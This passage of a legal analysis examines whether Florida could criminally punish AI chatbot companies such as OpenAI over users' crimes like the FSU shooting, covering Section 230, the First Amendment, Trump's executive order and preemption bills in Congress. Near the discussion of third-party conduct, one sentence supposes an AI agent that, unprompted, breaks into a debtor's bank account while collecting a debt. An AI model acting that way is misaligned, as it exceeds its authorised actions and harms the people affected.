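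In June, however, Seeborg dismissed the suit because a federal securities statute bars state-law claims of this type. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta itself had made the false statements, but that argument made their case a securities claim. Two similar suits failed on the same ground in July.

Earlier decisions from the same federal district support a similar conclusion. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the judge declined to grant immunity at the outset because Meta's tools had allegedly optimised the look of fraudulent advertisements. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), X kept its immunity although it used AI to moderate posts, which fits Congress's intent to protect moderation.

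Two rulings involved AI content that users had made and posted, so neither helps a company whose own model produced the content. Judge John Mendez held that Section 230 barred a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. In Minnesota, Judge Provinzino rejected X's Section 230 argument against the state's deepfake law. FindLaw explains that users can face charges under that law but the platform cannot, so X had less need for immunity.

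Libel suits over chatbots have not settled whether Section 230 applies either. A Georgia court refused to dismiss the radio host Mark Walters's claim that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of embezzlement, then ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary libel law. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

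### What the chatbot companies have argued

Defendants in the suits over deaths and violence have used Section 230 less than one might expect. OpenAI raised it in November 2025 against the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI argued in its filing that the statute barred the family's claims. But Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, an omission that AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, calls notable.

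OpenAI's position in the FSU cases is less clear. In its motion to dismiss one of them, the company argues that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. The plaintiffs attack Section 230 immunity in their complaint, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*, so they evidently expect OpenAI to invoke it.

### Suing over the design

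Even if a court thought that someone else had provided a chatbot's answers, Florida could argue that its case does not treat OpenAI as the publisher of those answers. The main authority is the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast the user was moving. Their parents alleged that Snap knew many users believed Snapchat would reward them for going over 100.

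The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and its duty to design a safe product had nothing to do with publishing. The filter could have encouraged speeding even if nobody had posted a picture with it. The judges added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for messages its users sent.

Many plaintiffs have since used this approach. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed a young woman. On 10 April, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general pursue a similar case over Instagram, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports. The Massachusetts ruling is useful to Uthmeier because a state was enforcing its own law, although the case was civil.

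The approach fails when the alleged defect is really the content. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims by a man who had used the dating app Grindr at 15 and was raped by adults he met there. He called the app defective for matching children with adults, but the court held that he was faulting Grindr for passing on its users' messages. Meta is making a similar argument against the California verdict. It says the plaintiff was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

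For Florida, the result would depend on how the legislature defines the crime. Making it an offence to release a chatbot without testing it would be consistent with *Lemmon*, because a company could commit that offence before the chatbot had answered anyone. An offence that requires the chatbot to help with a shooting would be harder to separate from the chatbot's words. Prosecutors could call a missing filter a design defect, but they would need the chatbot's answers to prove that the defect made a difference.

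### Two defences that pull apart

OpenAI would argue that ChatGPT's answers express the company's own choices if it claimed First Amendment protection as a speaker, but that someone else provided them if it claimed Section 230 immunity. Miers told Brown that chatbots express "the developers' own editorial framing". OpenAI would want a judge to find the same under the First Amendment, but Miers concluded from it that Section 230 does not apply.

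The federal appeals court in Philadelphia resolved this tension in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge in her feed. The court relied on *Moody*, which the Supreme Court had decided less than two months earlier. The appeals court concluded that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, then the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and not information from another provider, so Section 230 did not protect it.

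Techdirt, in its posts on *section 230*, called the decision "pure poppycock" and counts it among the rulings that have steadily weakened the law. The main objection, which is a good one, is that choosing what to carry is what publishers do, and Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of other people's content. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, but its readers still wrote the letters. If selecting content made it a company's own information, the company would lose its immunity whenever it exercised the judgement that Congress wanted to encourage.

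Gorsuch had noticed the same problem in *Gonzalez*. He said that choosing content might count as providing it under the First Amendment, but that Section 230 seems to use a different definition.

Other courts have declined to follow *Anderson*. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 barred a suit claiming that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston. That July, a New York appeals court dismissed suits against social media companies over the racist killings at a Buffalo supermarket and found *Anderson* unpersuasive. By three votes to two, it concluded that Section 230 protected the companies if their recommendations were third-party content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own expression.

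A chatbot company cannot count on the same result. Critics of *Anderson* distinguish choosing a video from making one, and ChatGPT makes its answers. A judge could therefore reject *Anderson* and still hold that OpenAI created the text. The First Amendment doesn't automatically protect a company's own speech either, because that speech could fall within an exception for speech that helps a crime.

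OpenAI may argue its free speech and Section 230 defences in the alternative, but its evidence for one could damage the other. If its engineers testify in detail about how they taught ChatGPT to discuss weapons, Florida will use that testimony to show that OpenAI helped to create the answers. OpenAI can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, which does not require it to claim authorship.

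Florida has a milder version of the same difficulty, but it could consistently call the answers OpenAI's creation under Section 230 and deny that they are OpenAI's expression under the First Amendment. Section 230's definition depends on who is responsible for creating information, whether or not anyone meant to express it. A company that sold a random poem generator, for example, would be responsible for the poems even though it didn't mean to express anything in them.

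### Bills to exclude AI

Congress could settle the matter by removing the immunity from AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in 2023 in the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have allowed civil claims and criminal charges under state or federal law against an online service when the conduct involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, but Ted Cruz objected, which blocked it (Fortune, 2025). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

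Hawley's bill would have removed Section 230 as an obstacle to all three versions of Florida's law. OpenAI might argue that Congress would not have needed such a bill if Section 230 already excluded chatbots. But courts give little weight to failed bills, and Hawley presented his as a clarification.

Brown calls the bill's blanket exclusion a mistake. She accepts that Section 230 should not protect AI companies in most cases, but thinks courts should be able to make exceptions, for example when a user manipulates a chatbot into producing something illegal. The exclusion also seems broad enough to cover a chatbot that only quotes a web page, which would give AI search tools less protection than ordinary search engines.

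In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 for every online service after two years. Congress had not repealed Section 230 by August 2026, when Techdirt wrote that courts were already changing the law while Congress talked about reform. That month, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. The decision should make it harder for companies in the western states to appeal before trial when a judge rejects the defence.

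## Executive orders and Justice Department suits against state AI laws

Congress left Section 230 unchanged, but President Donald Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He complained that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Opponents of Uthmeier's plan can cite the order as evidence that the White House does not want such laws. The order directs federal lawyers to look for legal grounds to block them, but it does not itself stop Florida from passing or enforcing one.

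### What the order tells federal officials to do

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructs federal officials, not states or companies. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The attorney general met that deadline with a memo of 9 January, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which drew the task force's members from several senior offices and the Civil Division.

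The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of onerous state laws and identify those the Task Force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. The department had neither finished nor announced the list by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and there is no reliable report that it has appeared since. The list could not have included Florida's plan, because Trump asked only about existing laws.

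The list was supposed to determine which states could receive certain federal money. In 2021 Congress funded a $42 billion program to bring broadband to places without it, and about $21 billion was left after the states' first proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Trump wanted to deny states with listed laws the part of this money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allows. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, was due to issue guidance in March but postponed it to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September NTIA invited new proposals for places that earlier rounds had missed and left other uses of the money to later guidance. Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance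 at the end of the month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

Trump also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. These might require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law, or not to enforce one while it receives the money. Such a condition would leave the state's law valid, but the state could lose grant money over it. The condition would need a basis in the statute that created the grant, because Congress controls federal spending. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Trump seems to have anticipated the need to show that relationship, since he told NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects.

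Two independent agencies also had tasks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has 90 days from the Commerce list's publication to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, so without a list it has no deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until 11 March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. It published a draft in July, almost four months late, and took comments until the end of that month. It is unclear whether the FTC has adopted a final version.

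Finally, Trump's advisers had to recommend legislation overriding conflicting state laws, which led to the White House's framework of March 2026. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or rules on a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions restrict only what the advisers may ask Congress to do, so the Task Force can still challenge a child safety law that it considers unlawful. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, therefore goes too far in describing child safety as exempt from "federal preemption efforts" in general.

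The White House has also said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That assurance, which nobody can enforce in court, might cover much of Florida's civil suit against OpenAI. It fits the criminal plan less well because the plan covers crimes of every kind.

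### Why the order does not displace state law

The Supremacy Clause does not cover a president's policy, which is neither a statute nor a treaty. An international court ruled that the United States had breached a treaty by not telling José Medellín and other Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. In 2005 George W. Bush responded with a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas, because a president's duty to carry out the law does not include a power to make it. Trump's policy on state AI laws is his own and lacks even the treaty that Bush was trying to comply with.

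*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) is also useful to Florida. Kansas had convicted immigrants of using other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs, and the immigrants argued that such prosecutions could upset federal enforcement priorities. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officers.

The administration might argue that AI is a matter of foreign policy, since Trump says the country is in a race with its adversaries. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. But those agreements dealt with the same insurance claims as California's law, and no international agreement deals with whether Florida may punish a company over a shooting in Tallahassee.

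Agencies can override state law only with power that Congress has given them. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the FCC's attempt to bar all states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. The FCC had just decided that it lacked authority to impose such rules itself, and the court found no other power that allowed it to stop the states. Congress has not given the FCC authority over chatbots. Even if it had, an FCC standard on what AI companies must report and disclose would not conflict with a state law against helping people commit crimes.

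The FTC has a somewhat stronger claim because Congress did give it power over deceptive business practices. In its draft policy statement, the FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's AI Act, which requires companies to prevent discrimination, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". In comments opposing the draft, EFF (2026) and other advocacy groups replied that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. They have the better argument, at least about this document, because a policy statement announces how an agency intends to enforce the law but does not create new law. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's statement, in the introduction to a rule, that its approval of a drug's label overrode certain state injury claims.

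OpenAI might still try to use the FTC's theory against Florida. The company says ChatGPT gave Ikner factual answers, and a law that punishes factual answers puts pressure on the company to change them. But OpenAI could obey both Florida and the FTC by having ChatGPT openly refuse to answer, since declining to explain a shotgun's safety deceives nobody. The two would conflict only if Florida required ChatGPT to give false instructions, which nobody has proposed.

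### What the Justice Department would have to prove

If the order does not displace a Florida law, the Task Force needs another legal ground to challenge it. Trump named two such grounds: unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Task Force may also use any other legal basis the Justice Department can find.

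Existing regulations are unlikely to help the Justice Department, because no federal rule governs when a chatbot company is responsible for its users' crimes. The department could instead rely on the First Amendment or Section 230, but OpenAI can make those arguments itself, and federal support would not change the law.

The federal government can sue a state directly, while a company has to sue state officials. But the government still needs a right of its own to enforce. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that it could not sue Philadelphia to stop police abuses against residents, because Congress had not authorised such suits. Florida could make the same objection if the Justice Department sued to protect the free-speech rights of OpenAI or its users. The government has more support for suing over interstate commerce. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an order the government had obtained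 against a rail strike, partly because the strike obstructed trade between the states.

### Interstate commerce and the price of pork

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly prevents states from favouring local businesses over outsiders. Florida's plan would treat a start-up in Miami the same as OpenAI. It would not be discriminatory just because most of the large companies it would cover are based elsewhere. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running petrol stations, even though every refiner it affected came from out of state.

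The department would therefore have to argue that Florida is regulating conduct in California. When someone in Tallahassee uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the engineers who built it may work in San Francisco, and the changes they make to comply with Florida law may affect users everywhere.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is a serious obstacle to that argument. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore much of the cost of new pens. The pork industry admitted that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state producers, but argued that a state may not control how businesses operate beyond its borders. All nine justices declined to prohibit every state law that has this practical effect. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that in a national market, many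 state laws affect how people behave elsewhere.

Florida would have a closer connection to a chatbot crime than California had to the pig confinement its voters objected to, which happened on farms in other states. If a man in Tallahassee uses a chatbot to plan a shooting there, the user, the victims and the crime are all in Florida, and the company has chosen to offer its service in the state.

The pork industry also argued that the law burdened interstate trade far more than it benefited California. It lost five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges had no sensible way to weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs, while others thought the industry had not alleged a large enough burden. Six justices still accepted that a law can fail this balancing test, so a court might consider a similar challenge from an AI company with good evidence of its costs.

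The challenge would probably still lose. Florida's law would aim to prevent crimes such as murder, and courts would hesitate to call that benefit small. A company could limit its costs by applying a stricter filter only to users in Florida, much as websites ask for proof of age only in some states. It might find it cheaper to change the model for everyone, but the pork producers lost despite a similar complaint about having to change their whole supply chain.

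Conflicting state laws would give the companies a better case. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring lorries to have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and drivers travelling between the two states would have had to change them. If Florida punished companies for failing to scan conversations for violent plans while another state banned the scanning, a company might face a similar problem. Even then, it could try to follow a different rule in each state, since software is easier to adapt to each state's law than mudguards are.

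The illustration of the no-fault version does not say where the crime must happen, so prosecutors could try to use it to charge OpenAI over a shooting in Atlanta by someone who had never been to Florida. Florida would then be punishing events with no real connection to the state, which *Ross* does not permit. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the offence to crimes committed at least partly in Florida. Even if they did not, the state's courts would probably read in that limit.

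### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

The administration first went to court against a state AI law in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. It joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had already filed over a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI alleged that the law violated several parts of the Constitution, HR Dive (2026) reported. The law applied to AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

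The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, basing its argument on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently because of race or sex. Colorado required companies to prevent their products from having worse effects on some groups, even if nobody intended the difference. The department apparently objected that a company can equalise results only by paying attention to race or sex. The department also objected to Colorado's exemption for discrimination intended to advance diversity or redress past discrimination, which it saw as permitting some discrimination and punishing the rest.

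This theory barely applies to Florida's plan. A law against chatbots that take part in crimes does not require a company to consider anyone's race or sex, and it has no exception for diversity. OpenAI could object that Florida treats chatbots differently from search engines, but courts uphold ordinary business distinctions if there is any rational reason for them. Chatbots give tailored advice, which would probably be reason enough.

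A 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join a suit over the denial of equal protection because of race, religion, sex or national origin. No equivalent statute covers suits about free speech or Section 230, so in a Florida case the Justice Department would need the judge's permission to join, or would have to file a brief without joining.

No ruling on the equal protection theory has been reported. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case because Colorado might change the law. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. Bloomberg Government reports that the order also barred penalties for alleged violations until two weeks after a decision on the injunction.

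Colorado's legislature then replaced the law in May. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* had suggested that the intervention might begin an effort to preempt state laws through litigation. If so, the administration got most of what it wanted from the first attempt without a ruling. But it is hard to say how much the department contributed, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 after complaints from business and its own governor. The FTC's July draft still used the Colorado law as an example of state interference, although Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the law was by then "already repealed". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) calls it "since-revised".

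### The brief against Minnesota's law

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining a case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited Trump's order, warned about national security and objected that Minnesota's ban was broader than federal law. The department said the state's definition would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

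This case is more worrying for Florida. Minnesota's legislators had passed the ban almost unanimously to protect people from sexual abuse, and the Justice Department entered the dispute despite the White House's assurance about consumers and children. The objection about breadth could also apply to Uthmeier's plan, since federal complicity law requires intent and his plan might not. But states punish many things that Congress does not, and a state crime is not invalid merely because it covers more than a federal one.

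xAI has not benefited so far. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains, the judge also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. A company that wants to stop a Florida law before it takes effect should therefore sue soon after the governor signs it, even if the Justice Department is willing to help.

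Later, in November, the department formed a group to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Federal prosecutors who pursue AI misuse may sympathize more with Uthmeier's aims than lawyers who challenge state laws do, but the prosecutors may also prefer to handle such cases themselves.

### Pressure on Florida's legislature

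The White House can discourage a state law without suing anyone. In February 2026 it told Utah's legislators that it opposed a Republican-sponsored AI safety bill, and the bill failed. A threat to withhold broadband money can have a similar effect even if its legal basis is doubtful, because legislators cannot be sure that a court would restore the funds.

Still, many states have ignored the pressure. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Republican-led states including Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children. These laws are narrower than Uthmeier's plan and closer to what the White House said it would tolerate.

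Florida was more cautious. Governor DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" in December 2025, a week before Trump signed the order. It included parental controls on children's use of companion chatbots, a subject covered by the order's child-safety exception. DeSantis correctly argued that an executive order could not override state legislation. The state Senate passed the bill, but it died in the House in 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez said federal lawmakers should lead on AI.

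Perez's explanation suggests the push for a national standard mattered in Florida even though no court had enforced it. But he and DeSantis had been fighting over the budget and other issues since early 2025, so the House may have had other reasons to reject the governor's bill.

Neither Perez nor DeSantis will hold the same office when the 2027 session opens in March. Perez's term as Speaker ended in November 2026, and House Republicans had chosen Sam Garrison of Clay County to lead the chamber for the next two years. Term limits require DeSantis to leave office in January. Uthmeier, who was once DeSantis's chief of staff, will have to win over a new governor, who can veto the bill. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Uthmeier will also be asking the House for more than DeSantis did, because it refused to pass parental controls and would now have to approve criminal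 penalties.

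## Bills in Congress that would override state AI laws

Even if Uthmeier wins over the House and the new governor, Congress could override the resulting law by statute, something Trump could not do with Executive Order 14365. In March 2026 the White House told Congress what it wanted such a statute to contain, and one of its requests nearly describes the Florida plan.

### The White House framework

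The last part of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

The FSU case, as Uthmeier presents it, fits those words almost exactly. Ikner would be the third party, the shooting the unlawful conduct, and a fine or suspension the penalty. "Penalize" covers both criminal and civil sanctions, so Florida could not avoid preemption by switching from one to the other.

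The administration also recommends stopping states from unduly burdening people who use AI for things that would be lawful without it. If fear of prosecution kept companies from answering a hunter's question about his shotgun, they could argue that this recommendation covers Florida's law too.

The request protects only "developers", a word the administration did not define. Uthmeier's plan seems to cover owners and distributors as well. If Congress copied the word without defining it, Florida might be unable to prosecute OpenAI but free to prosecute a small business that offers ChatGPT to its customers. Congress would probably fix this, because OpenAI has much more control over the model than the small business does.

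An exception would let states keep their "traditional police powers" to enforce *laws of general applicability* against AI developers and users. These laws, such as murder and fraud statutes, apply to everyone and do not single out AI. The administration adds that these powers include "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers".

The word "including" suggests that the "particular laws" are examples of general laws, and the administration's section on children refers to "generally applicable laws". Florida could still read "particular laws" as permission to write AI-specific rules on those subjects. That reading would help a bill limited to chatbots that assist child abusers or fraudsters, but it would do little for a criminal offense that covers shootings on a university campus.

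### Two charges over one robbery

Suppose Congress enacts the framework as written, and a man uses a chatbot to plan an armed robbery in Jacksonville. The company's emails show that a manager knew the model often gave robbers useful help and released it anyway. Nobody at the company had heard of this man.

Prosecutors could first charge the company under section 777.011, Florida's complicity statute. It covers getaway drivers and software firms alike, so it is a law of general applicability, which the exception preserves. But the state must prove a conscious intent that the robbery be committed. The emails show only that the manager tolerated a risk, so the charge would probably fail.

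Prosecutors could instead charge the company with the recklessness version of a new AI crime, and the emails may then be enough to convict. But only a company that controls an AI system can commit this offence, so the exception does not apply, and the company could ask the judge to dismiss the case before trial.

The framework would therefore block the charge Florida could prove, leaving it with one it can hardly prove. Supporters would say the exception is meant to do this, since AI companies should obey the same criminal law as everyone else. An article in Just Security objects that the companies resist general laws too. In the suits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers deny liability under both product and negligence law. But a defendant is entitled to argue that a law does not cover what it did, and Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed anyway. The objection is more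 persuasive about complicity, because the intent requirement would protect a careless company even if the judge rejected every other defence.

The two parts of the framework also conflict, because complicity always involves someone else's crime. If the ban on penalties for "a third party's unlawful conduct" took priority over the exception for general laws, Florida could not prosecute even a company that wanted the robbery to happen. The administration is very unlikely to have intended that. A court could avoid this result by reasoning that complicity law punishes the helper for his own deliberate help, but it would be better for Congress to state which rule prevails.

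Florida might try to qualify for the exception with a bill that doesn't mention AI, such as one making it a crime for any business to recklessly supply a product or service that helps someone break the law. Gun shops, banks and phone companies would oppose that, and a crime that also covered publishers would have even worse First Amendment problems. Legislators could exempt those businesses until only chatbot companies were left, but judges might then consider whom the law actually covers, not just its wording. The Supreme Court did this in 1993 with ordinances on killing animals in Hialeah, a city near Miami. The ordinances had so many exceptions that they covered almost nothing except Santería sacrifices. That case was about religious freedom, but a court could easily use the same approach to decide whether a law is really general.

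### A third party's crime or the company's own design

Uthmeier would probably deny that he wants to punish anyone for a third party's conduct. In his view, the chatbot took part in the crime, and the company is responsible for what it built. If he is right, the White House's wording might not protect OpenAI.

Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, argues that design obligations are hard to separate from third-party liability for generative AI, because a chatbot's design and its user's input together produce the output. She thinks some laws are clearly about design. For example, California requires companion chatbot operators to have protocols for users in crisis, and an operator without them breaks the law regardless of what users do. A duty to keep monitoring users, or to change safeguards as their behaviour changes, is more open to challenge, because a company can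 argue that the state is penalising it for what users did. Tran suggests states may respond by passing only narrow mandates.

Her California example suggests asking whether the company would still be guilty if the user had never committed a crime. An operator without a crisis protocol would still be guilty, as would a company that broke a law against releasing untested models. But under all three versions of Florida's law, OpenAI would have committed no offence if Ikner had asked ChatGPT the same questions and then harmed no one.

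That favours OpenAI but isn't conclusive. A drunk driver is guilty of manslaughter only if somebody dies, but the state is still punishing him for his own conduct. Florida could argue that a shooting likewise makes a company's existing recklessness worth prosecuting. The comparison is imperfect because the driver kills the victim himself, whereas a gunman has to decide to act on what a chatbot told him.

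The mental state therefore matters more here than it does under Section 230. The no-fault version is the most vulnerable, because all the state would have to prove about the company's behaviour is that it controlled the system. Under the recklessness version, a jury would at least judge a decision that someone at the company made. The intent version punishes deliberate help, which is the company's own conduct under any interpretation. But even a law that survives this argument might be preempted if Congress granted the White House's broader request to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

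A ban on penalizing developers for a third party's conduct does not protect them when no third party has done anything unlawful. For example, a user might lawfully ask an AI agent to collect a debt, and the agent might, without being instructed to, break into the debtor's bank account and take the money.

### The shield for gun makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields the gun industry from most suits over its customers' crimes, and Smith & Wesson used it to defend against a suit by Mexico. The White House's proposed ban on penalties would go further by also blocking criminal cases. The gun law covers only civil suits and administrative proceedings, so a state can still prosecute a gun maker.

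The gun law also has an exception that lets a suit go ahead if the company knowingly broke a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that the state's general criminal nuisance law did not qualify, because the exception covers statutes that regulate guns or clearly concern their sale. New York passed a nuisance law specifically for the gun industry in 2021, and the same court rejected the industry's challenge to it in 2025.

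The gun shield gives states that want to get around it a reason to write laws about guns, whereas the White House framework would be most likely to override laws about AI. If Congress copied the gun model instead, Florida could give chatbot companies specific duties, such as running certain safety tests, and a company that knowingly ignored them would lose its protection. The no-fault version would not fit that model, because a company could be guilty regardless of what it knew.

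The gun law lets victims sue over a defective design, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the harm. A similar clause for AI would probably defeat most design claims over the FSU shooting. The White House did not ask for one, so Florida can still make its argument about design.

Giving OpenAI the same protection would be harder to justify, because a gun maker usually has no contact with the buyer after the sale, while OpenAI's system responds to each question as the user asks it and can refuse to answer.

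### What the drafts in Congress contain

Congress had recently rejected a much broader proposal than the one the White House was making. In 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung 2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

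The most detailed proposal since then is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combines limits on state laws with federal safety rules for the largest developers. Obernolte and Trahan released the text on 4 June as a discussion draft to collect comments before formally introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

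In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described its terms for Reuters based on interviews with aides and others close to the talks. Three days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that nobody had published the text.

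| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would keep | Duration | Florida's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium passed by the House, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Laws with criminal penalties, among others | Ten years | Spared |
| White House framework, March 2026 | AI laws that impose undue burdens; penalties for a third party's crimes | General laws; zoning; rules on a state's own use of AI | No limit proposed | Overridden, unless it counts as punishing the company's own conduct |
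| Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | General laws; common-law remedies; laws on deployment and use | Three years | Mostly spared |
| Senate talks, as Rozen reported in September 2026 | Laws on certain risks from AI models | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably spared |

The House's 2025 preemption measure exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty, so Uthmeier's plan would have qualified. The later proposals from the White House and from Obernolte and Trahan omit that exemption, so criminal penalties would no longer automatically protect Florida's plan from preemption.

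Under the June draft, whether a state law would be overridden depends mainly on when the activity it regulates takes place. "Development" covers what a developer does before making a model available for use, and states could still regulate what happens from then on. ChatGPT allegedly answered Ikner long after its release, so a crime based on its answers would probably survive in all three versions.

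OpenAI's best argument would be against the recklessness version. The draft's definition of development includes deciding, before release, whether a model is safe enough, and a jury would examine that decision if a manager had released a model despite its known failure rate. Florida would reply that nobody commits the offence until the chatbot helps with a crime, and that the draft preserves laws on activities after deployment. I think Florida has the better argument, because a law can treat an earlier decision as evidence of guilt without specifically regulating how companies develop models.

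The draft would cause more trouble for a state duty to test models before release, an alternative that raises fewer problems under the First Amendment and Section 230. Such a duty regulates development, so Florida could not enforce it while the federal provision lasted. Legislators might rewrite it as a ban on offering an untested chatbot in Florida, since offering a chatbot is part of deployment. A company could fairly object that the ban imposes the same duty.

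Obernolte and Trahan would replace such state rules with audits by licensed organisations. A large developer that broke the audit rules could face civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general, including Uthmeier, could opt in and sue to collect them. The federal law would help him little in a case like FSU, however, because the audits concern "catastrophic risk", which the draft limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

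The draft's criminal provisions also target people who use AI to commit crimes, rather than the companies whose chatbots they use. They would raise the maximum fines for fraud, money laundering and impersonating federal officials when the offender uses AI.

The Senate bill's effect is less certain. It would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and would block states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. One aide gave Rozen the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If the final list contains only risks on that scale, the bill would block at most a few applications of the Florida plan. It would block more if the list also included violent crime.

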